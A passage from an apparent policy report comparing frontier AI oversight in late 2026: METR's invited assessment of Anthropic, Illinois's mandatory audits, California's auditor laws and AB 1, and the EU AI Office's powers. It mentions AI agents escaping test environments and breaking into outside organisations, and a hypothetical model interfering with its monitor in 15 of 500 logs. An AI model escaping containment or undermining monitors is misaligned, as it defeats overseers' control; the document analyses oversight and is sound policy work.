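The available prices give no sign that safety news frightened investors. On November 17, a week after Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, the expected price was still between $70 and $78. The next day the company sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, although American share indexes had hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Investors might have paid more for a company with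 better safety news, or the speed-up might have attracted them, but the price alone isn't enough to tell.

Inquisitr reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a video for investors that the company had to manage AI's risks carefully while delivering its benefits and running a viable business.

Unhappy shareholders could do little except sell. Anthropic's founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board. This arrangement protects the company from investor pressure for more safety as well as for less.

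Corporate customers could respond to safety information by buying less, but Anthropic's revenue figures provide no evidence that they did. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, when the company published the August report. Growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, but a company of that size could hardly have kept up the earlier rate, and half of the quarter had passed before the report came out. The figures also end in September, too early to show any response to METR's assessment or the prospectus.

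Insurers could raise premiums or refuse cover. Some already use general AI exclusions, but these give Anthropic no reason to behave better than its rivals. An insurer that charged a developer more after a bad METR review would be much better evidence for the market mechanism.

### An assessor by invitation

METR obtained internal data in eleven weeks without a subpoena. California's attorney general says he struggled to get the same kind of data from OpenAI even with a subpoena. METR also corrected the public's understanding of a risk that Anthropic had described too reassuringly. Wijk and colleagues worried that harsh reports would discourage developers from inviting outsiders, but Anthropic gave METR far greater access in August after receiving a bad review in May.

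The company's own reports also deserve some credit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical at first but came round because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it had no duty to disclose. His praise depends on the assumption that the company is not leaving out the worst, which an outside assessor can test better than a reader can.

Anthropic nonetheless set the limits of that test. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and says that its access exceeded its expectations. But it cannot work without access, and Anthropic would face only some embarrassment if it refused in future. A developer with worse figures might never invite an outside assessor, and the public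 would then know the least about the company that most warrants concern.

Brinsa wants an audit that a second team could repeat. Nobody can repeat this one from the published text, but publishing everything may be a bad idea, because the redacted details might well help other developers accelerate. The details are also commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have wanted to remove them even if they posed no danger. These are good reasons to keep the evidence from rivals, but not from a public authority that can hold it in confidence. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, urges Congress to subpoena the full report and the rest of what Anthropic knows. A subpoena would reach one company once, whereas compulsory audits of the kind Illinois has adopted would recur.

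## Illinois and the move to mandatory independent audits

Anthropic invited METR to assess its research speed-up and could choose not to invite it again. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It is the first American law to require such audits, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a step from transparency to verification.

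Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's SB 53. The Illinois act has the same computing and revenue thresholds for large developers and the same ten topics for a safety framework. It also defines a critical safety incident the same way, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have gone unreported in Illinois too.

### What the auditor checks

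The auditor checks whether the developer complied with one section of the act. That section contains the duties that Illinois copied from SB 53 on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor only has to check whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its own framework, not whether it reported every incident to the state.

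Developers must start publishing and following a framework on January 1, 2028, the same day the audit requirement begins. An audit that spring would cover only a few months of conduct, so the first informative reports will probably come late in 2028 or in 2029. A company that qualifies as large after January 1, 2028, has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. An Illinois auditor could ask Northlake for the 500 logs on which it based the word "rare" in its summary to the state, find the 15 cases of interference and the nine that the monitor missed, and report that the summary was misleading. An auditor could also have found out whether OpenAI ever assigned the risk tiers that the Midas Project could not find in its published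 reports.

The act does not define "reasonably necessary" or provide a way to settle disputes about it. "Materials" clearly includes documents and logs, but it is less clear that the auditor has a right to run new tests on the model or interview the staff who ran the old ones. Northlake may also require the auditor to read everything on site without copying or taking notes, which would make it hard to keep a count of 15 across 500 logs.

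The auditor must then write a report on whether the developer "substantially complied", describing any material deviations and the reasons for them. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. It must list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, the methods they used and the kind of information they saw, and the lead auditor must sign it.

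The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It can redact for the same reasons as under SB 53. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

The developer sends only the redacted copy of the report to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If those officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. Legislators seem to have expected officials to sometimes obtain unredacted reports and auditors' working papers, because they exempted both from the state's public records law. But the act gives officials no simple way to get them, and California's experience with OpenAI suggests that a subpoena can be slow.

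### A weak promise, faithfully kept

SB 315 requires the auditor to check a developer's compliance, but does not require a judgment on whether its framework is good enough. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the task as auditing compliance and assessing the internal controls for it, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the result a compliance audit. The auditor's recommendations need only cover how the developer could comply better.

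The act does not require a broader audit, though two passages might suggest one. A framework must describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model, but the auditor only has to establish that the company carried out the review it described. The act also lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law if that law requires independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". That condition applies only to the federal law and does not add to what the Illinois auditor must do.

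Suppose Northlake and a rival, Southmere, have equally capable models. Each company runs the same pathogen exercise, and volunteers at each succeed in 24 of 40 attempts, or 60 percent. Southmere's framework makes the same promise Northlake once made, with a trigger of one in three. Northlake has since raised its trigger to nine in ten and published a justification.

| | Northlake | Southmere |
|---|---|---|
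| Promise | Three weeks of outside testing if volunteers succeed more than nine times in ten | Three weeks of outside testing if volunteers succeed more than one time in three |
| Result | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| What the company did | Released the model with no outside testing | Released the model after ten days of outside testing |
| Auditor's finding | Complied | Material deviation |
| Highest fine for a first violation | None | $1 million |

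Southmere took more care but got the worse report. Next year it can pay for the full three weeks of testing, or spend less by changing "three weeks" to "one week" in its framework. The auditor would have no grounds to object as long as Southmere published the change on time and gave a reason.

The ban on misleading statements does bring the auditor closer to assessing the model's actual risk. If Northlake told the public that its model gave novices no meaningful help, an auditor could compare that claim with the 60 percent figure. But Northlake could avoid that comparison by saying less, and a statement made reasonably and in good faith does not violate the act.

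Checking compliance is still worth doing because most promises in a framework concern what happens inside the company, where an auditor may be the only outsider who can tell whether the company kept them. Outsiders could tell that the model card for Grok 4 was missing only because xAI's promise concerned a public document.

### What follows a bad finding

After a bad audit, the developer has to publish the finding, but the audit does not oblige it to fix anything, delay a release or withdraw a model. The attorney general may then sue, and nobody else can sue under the act. A company that broke its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

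Even so, the Illinois attorney general, unlike California's, will get a signed report every year, although a developer could redact the most important passage.

The fines are low enough that refusing an audit could be cheaper than having one. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, a developer that refused it would risk a fine of $1 million the first time and $3 million the next. A famous company would be more likely to buy a cheap audit from an undemanding firm than to defy the law so openly. The act's penalties fall only on developers, so a careless auditor risks little beyond a damaged reputation.

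### How Illinois compares with a fuller standard

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, appeared six months before Pritzker signed SB 315 and describes a much more demanding audit. The auditor would compare a company's conduct with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Northlake would pass the first comparison but could fail the third if other developers acted on scores well below nine in ten.

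| | Brundage and colleagues | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor measures against | The company's policies, the law and industry best practice | One section of the act, which includes following the framework |
| Risks | Misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction | Catastrophic risk |
| Access | Model internals, training processes, use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, depending on the level of assurance | "All materials reasonably necessary" |
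| Timing | Regular reviews, reviews after major changes, and continuous monitoring | Once a year |
| Who gets the full report | The board, executives and in some cases regulators | The developer |
| Who supervises auditors | An "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation | No one under the act |

The strongest part of Illinois's SB 315 is how much of the company the auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues warn that testing a model in isolation can mislead, because harm also depends on the company's security, its management and how it uses models it never releases. SB 315 covers internal use and requires the auditor to examine who has authority inside the company.

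The yearly audit Illinois requires is weakest on timing. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, adding a review after a new release or a serious incident, and using software to monitor whatever changes from day to day. Anthropic has published five versions of its framework since February 2026. A yearly auditor would have to work out which version applied when, and might not examine a dangerous release until eleven months after it came out.

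Illinois also does not specify how certain the auditor has to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show readers how much an audit relies on trust in the company. At level one, the auditor of Northlake's monitoring test would rely heavily on results Northlake supplied, and could draw conclusions mainly about that one system. At level two, the auditor would see more internal information, take less on trust and consider the company as a whole, perhaps by reading the raw logs and talking to the researcher who thought the tests were too short. At level three, the auditor would take even less on trust. At level four, the auditor could rule out the possibility that Northlake had kept a second set of logs.

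An audit at either level one or level two could satisfy the Illinois act. The audit's company-wide scope resembles level two, but an auditor could cover much of that scope by reading documents the company prepared. The report has to describe the auditor's methods, so an expert reader should be able to tell which level the audit reached, though most readers would see only that the company passed.

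Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own tests instead of confirming that the company ran the tests it picked. This is probably the most important difference for catastrophic risk, since a company can run a poor test and report the result accurately.

### California starts with the auditors

California removed mandatory audits from SB 53 in 2025. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 sets up a way for the state to recognise competent auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register of them.

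The final text of California's SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the methods for doing so. The agency must consider the auditors' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor, taking into account false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

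The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organizations must report annually on their methods and any funding changes relevant to their independence. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

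An early version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, and under the final law a developer's audit to a recognised standard is relevant in such a case but does not decide it. That seems wise while the standards do not yet exist, though it gives developers less reason to volunteer.

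AB 1405 is stricter about who may sell audits. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open its register of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

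The independence rules in AB 1405 appear to have become looser. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous twelve months. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit and a general ban on interests that would impair the auditor's independence. The twelve-month wait may have been dropped because it would have excluded some of the few people who know the work.

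Illinois will require audits in 2028 but won't accredit auditors, while California will have a register of auditors in 2029 but won't require developers to use them. Under SB 315, an Illinois developer could still hire an auditor that California has designated, and a cautious developer might well do so. Virginia may follow California. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that a 2026 Virginia law directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors.

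### Evaluators inside the company

On December 7, 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, which would go much further. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would amend SB 53 and place "state-assigned embedded evaluators" inside large frontier developers, which it defines as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development.

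Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of an incident would cover the escapes of summer 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or require a company to disclose information about one.

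The bill would fix two of the main weaknesses in the Illinois audit. Northlake could not shop for a lenient auditor, because the state would assign its auditor. An on-site evaluator could also learn about the nine missed cases in the week they happened, while Northlake could still change how it used the model. But an evaluator who works beside a company's engineers for months may come to share their view of what is normal. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new one would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

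In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses AB 1, provided that legislators fix its technical problems, and describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". Mowshowitz notes that the bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure, and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor, and several OpenAI employees have welcomed the bill.

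AB 1 is still a proposal. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. Congress could override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced that draft, but if it became law in 2027, it might also suspend the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

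### Too few auditors, and no agreed standard

METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year, to study one question, the pace of research, at one company. If each of the ten topics in a framework took as long, an audit would take more than five person-years, and auditing ten companies would take more than fifty. Most topics should take less time to check than the pace of research. Even so, the auditing industry barely exists, and it would have to find dozens of specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

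SB 315 gives the industry eighteen months from signature to prepare, whereas the audit clause that California dropped from SB 53 would have allowed more than four years. SB 315 also accepts auditors that bring in outside experts, and Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. This widens the supply of auditors but could let in an accounting firm that understands internal controls and has to take a contractor's word for everything about the models. A legal duty to be audited should increase the supply in the longer run, since few people will build an auditing firm before it has clients. The shortage of auditors is a good argument for keeping audits modest in the first years and describing them modestly, but a weaker one for having no audits.

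The lack of standards is a related problem. SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from financial auditing, where such standards exist. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports the audit laws, writes that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

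The narrowness of the Illinois audit is an advantage here. An auditor can check whether Southmere's outside team worked for three weeks without deciding how much risk society should accept. To tell Northlake that nine in ten is too high, the auditor would need to use someone else's standard or invent one. California's working groups could supply part of that standard. If they don't, a few private auditors would be deciding how dangerous a model may be, which legislators ought to decide.

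### Who pays the auditor

SB 315 lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. SB 813 has a similar rule on fees. These rules prevent crude bribery, but the auditor still faces ordinary commercial pressure because a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire another firm next year.

The Transparency Coalition points out that auditors stake their reputations on what they sign, and that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them. An auditor's reputation suffers only after a failure becomes public, which is too late when the risk is catastrophic.

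Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and experiments with auditors' pay in other industries suggest that such changes can matter. The Illinois act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it, so legislators could have the state collect audit fees in the same way and appoint the auditor.

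### Leaks, cost and false reassurance

An auditor with deep access would see material that a rival, a foreign government or a terrorist might want. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise what the team can't see directly. Using an AI system would need care, since the company might also control it.

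SB 315 restricts copying and note-taking to address the fear of leaks, but these restrictions may go too far. An auditor who leaves without any record of the evidence can't easily defend a finding that the company disputes, and a second auditor can't check it. Auditors could instead keep notes under their own control in a secure room on the company's premises, which would protect the material while hindering the audit less.

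Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that SB 315 covers. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost the smallest of them 1 percent of its yearly revenue, and would cost Anthropic about 0.03 percent of what it earned in the third quarter of 2026. The time engineers spend answering the auditor's questions may matter more, and so may duplicate audits if several states each require their own. In a blog post quoted by CIO Dive, OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, and Illinois already allows developers to comply through an equivalent federal law.

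The state has costs too. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the auditor register. That is a lot to spend on a register when frontier developers don't have to hire the auditors on it, but fairly little if audits become compulsory.

The most serious objection is that audits could give false reassurance, and an accurate audit could make this worse. Northlake's clean report would be true, but a hospital or government department choosing a model might still read "complied with its safety framework" as "safe" and prefer Northlake to Southmere. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and under SB 315 a developer can make that more likely by writing a framework with requirements that are easy to meet.

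Legislators could reduce the danger with a simple requirement that every published audit state, at the top, the level of assurance the auditor reached and whether the auditor judged the framework adequate. For Northlake, the second answer would be "no judgement made", which might lead its customers to ask why its trigger was nine in ten.

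## The European Union: detailed reports to the regulator

California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the state short summaries of their internal risk assessments. By contrast, a developer that follows the EU's code of practice sends its full framework and a detailed report on each model to the regulator, the AI Office, which is a department of the European Commission. The developer has to publish at most summaries of these documents.

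### The AI Act and its code

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer Europeans the most advanced general-purpose models. These models may carry "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm that their advanced capabilities make possible. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act applies wherever the company is based. The company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

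The Act states these duties briefly. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into ten detailed commitments on safety and security. Companies choose whether to sign, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a signatory complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

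*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice. X, which belongs to the same group as the developer xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. It must still comply with the Act, but the AI Office may have to ask it for information that the signatories have promised to send unprompted.

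### What the AI Office receives

The European code demands more than SB 53, which only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework. The code names four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier already reached. It must justify the risks it accepts, add a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if the risks meet its own criteria.

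The company still writes those criteria, so Northlake could keep its trigger of nine in ten for the pathogen exercise. But it would have to justify that number to an office that also reads Southmere's framework, which sets the trigger at one in three. The code requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", which gives officials grounds to ask why Northlake's is so much weaker. An Illinois auditor checks only whether Northlake kept its promise, so it has no grounds to ask that question.

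The company must finalise its framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. At least once a year, it must also assess whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate.

A separate document, the model report, covers the model itself. It must include:

- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail
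- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows
- an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months

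Northlake could tell California that its model's interference with the monitor was "rare". Under the European code, it would have to report the figure of 15 in 500, explain the test and attach at least five logs chosen at random. All five would probably look innocent. The chance that they include at least one of the 15 cases is

$$1-\frac{\binom{485}{5}}{\binom{500}{5}} \approx 0.14$$

or about one in seven. The code makes up for this in two ways. Northlake must add any particular logs that materially affect an understanding of the risk, which should cover the nine cases that the monitor missed. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample, and 90 logs would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 15.

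Officials are less likely to see the memo in which a Northlake researcher argued that the tasks were too short. The model report must explain uncertainties about how people will use the model, but the code does not require a company to attach its staff's objections. Northlake would have to keep a record of the key decisions in its risk assessment and show it to the AI Office on request, so an official who asked for it might find the memo.

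The model report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends its reasons for release. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, and can do so before any official has read the report.

A company may never have to report on a model it doesn't release. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, and when they report on a released model, they must say whether they have used it to build or oversee other models. But OpenAI might never have owed the AI Office a report on the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack. California's summaries are much less detailed, but they cover internal use.

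### Outside tests of the model

Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it, according to the rule quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A company that uses no outside evaluator must show in its model report that one of the code's exceptions applies. Outside testing checks for danger more directly than the Illinois audit does, because an evaluator could find that Northlake's model helps novices grow a pathogen even if Northlake had kept every promise in its framework.

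The evaluator must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. The developer still chooses the evaluator, but it must explain its choice to the AI Office and describe the access and resources it provided. Officials can then see whether the evaluator had, for example, a week with the model's full records or only an afternoon with the public product.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. The evaluators must be able to use the version with the fewest safeguards, and to read the model's written reasoning if it is available. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It also can't normally delay publication of their findings by more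 than 30 business days. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic could each redact any non-public information from the investigations they invited METR to carry out.

These evaluators have a right to access the model but not the company's staff or internal messages. They could discover that a safeguard fails, but would be unlikely to learn that managers had ignored a warning about it.

### Updates, and what the public sees

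A company must update its model report when it has reason to believe its argument for safety no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include new capabilities, a serious incident and a near miss. Northlake might have to revise its report after an agent's harmless escape into a shipping company's network, even if the escape did not count as a serious incident.

If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that makes an update necessary, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also send a new report on each of its most capable released models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. Each update needs a changelog. The AI Office can compare the full texts, so it could find a revision that the changelog left out.

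The public is entitled to much less information. Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove details to protect their safeguards or commercial secrets. A published report needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and signatories need not publish anything about a model that is no riskier than an earlier one.

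The company first decides whether publication is necessary, and outsiders would find it hard to contest that decision without seeing the report. Large developers also covered by SB 53 have to publish their frameworks in California anyway, so Europeans may learn more about a model from California's law than from their own.

### The AI Office's powers

The Act gives the Commission four main powers, which it exercises through the AI Office.

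| Power | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | Demand documents and answers from a company |
| Evaluations | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it |
| Corrective measures | Require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Fines | Impose up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), when officials evaluate a model, they may demand access to its weights, its source code and the computers that run it, even beyond the access the company gives its own employees. They can also make the company switch off any logging of what they do, which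 it could otherwise use to watch the tests and prepare its next model for them.

The Commission chooses its own experts, so a developer cannot pick a lenient one. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with developers in at least the previous twelve months, but the regulation does not automatically exclude experts with such ties. The rule could still cause difficulties, because the people best able to test a frontier model have often worked with the company that built it.

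In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model's release without first opening formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Europe's system falls short of licensing because the Commission can't block a release without such evidence.

### From August to December 2026

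The duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Before August 2026 the AI Office relied on cooperation. It held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it still turns to these first. Cooperation could be slow. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on one such delay in September. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had earlier pointed out that access would become mandatory in August where necessary.

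The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their systemic-risk duties. Mätzler describes the earlier approach as very cooperative and found the first request less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", implied. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

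OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating both companies after their agents broke into outside organisations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

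The investigation may expose a gap in the law. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption puts pre-release testing beyond the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The lawyers' argument seems stronger for OpenAI's unreleased prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers apply to released models, even though some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

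On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, and that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. So far, the Commission appears to have used only its power to request information.

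Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do next. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The safety team's size is the closest public figure for the number of technical staff, though some of the team may not be engineers. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget.

METR's pace at Anthropic suggests that a full examination of one company would take five person-years. At that rate, the whole safety team could examine about seven companies a year if it did nothing else. That is close to the number of leading developers, but the team also has to read model reports, handle incidents and keep up with research.

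A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying AI systems, is the Office's lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that the panel held a special meeting in October on loss of control and on AI systems that improve themselves. The AI Office has also asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations", according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

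### What a fine deters

Suppose Northlake has yearly revenue of $20 billion. California could fine it at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European limit is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Northlake, that would be $600 million, 600 times the California maximum.

Now suppose that Northlake could save $10 million by skipping some safety tests that it had promised to run. If it cares only about money, it will skip them unless the expected fine is larger than the saving. With *p* as the chance of a fine, *F* as its size and *s* as the saving, the law deters Northlake only if

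$$p \times F > s$$

| | SB 53 | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $600 million |
| Share of yearly revenue | 0.005% | 3% |
| Expected fine if the chance is 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| Expected fine if the chance is 1% | $10,000 | $6 million |
| Chance of a fine needed to outweigh a $10 million saving | Even certainty is not enough | More than 1.7% |

California's fine for a single violation could not deter Northlake even if the state caught every one. Europe's fine of up to 3 percent of turnover could deter it, but only if Northlake expected the maximum and the chance of receiving it were better than about one in sixty. Even the maximum would make little difference if the AI Office never examined Northlake's tests.

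These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat. A court could count several violations of SB 53, although it would take 600 to reach the European figure. The Commission is also unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offence. And Northlake would worry about its reputation under either law.

Europe also has a better chance of catching a violation, because the AI Office can question the reports it receives and test the model itself. The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so a whistleblower who comes forward late could still expose the company to a fine. But a company that leaves an embarrassing test out of its model report may be almost as safe in Europe as in California until someone tells the AI Office or an official asks about such tests.

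For some companies, losing access to the European market would be worse than the fine. If Northlake earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a ban on all its models there would cost it about $11 million a day in sales. After 55 days, it would have lost as much as the largest fine. A ban would also take those models away from European businesses that depend on them, which may make the Commission reluctant to impose one.

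### Too much paperwork?

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gave the main industry objection when the company refused to sign the code in July 2025. He argued that it created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would slow the development of frontier AI in Europe.

Complying with the code takes a good deal of work. A developer may have to finish a full risk assessment before releasing a significant change to a model, and the leading companies change their models often. They also have to prepare one set of documents for the EU and another for the American states. Words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" appear throughout the code, and a company may not know what they mean until the AI Office objects.

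The cost of reporting is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Anthropic already publishes long risk reports that no law requires. The code also lets developers reuse earlier reports, cover closely related models in one document and skip some steps for models that are no riskier than earlier ones. Smaller companies may include less detail.

The length of these reports could be a bigger problem for the AI Office than for the companies. A developer could bury a bad result on page 140 of an otherwise excellent report, and the 38 people in the safety team might not have time to find it. The code does not require companies to put the most worrying evidence first. A short list of the results that came closest to changing the company's decision would help officials more than a longer report.

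### The cost of confidentiality

Developers can tell a regulator things that they would not publish. The European code requires them to report some of the kinds of information that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A model report must outline the methods the company plans to use over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems, and describe new techniques that could materially change the risks. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

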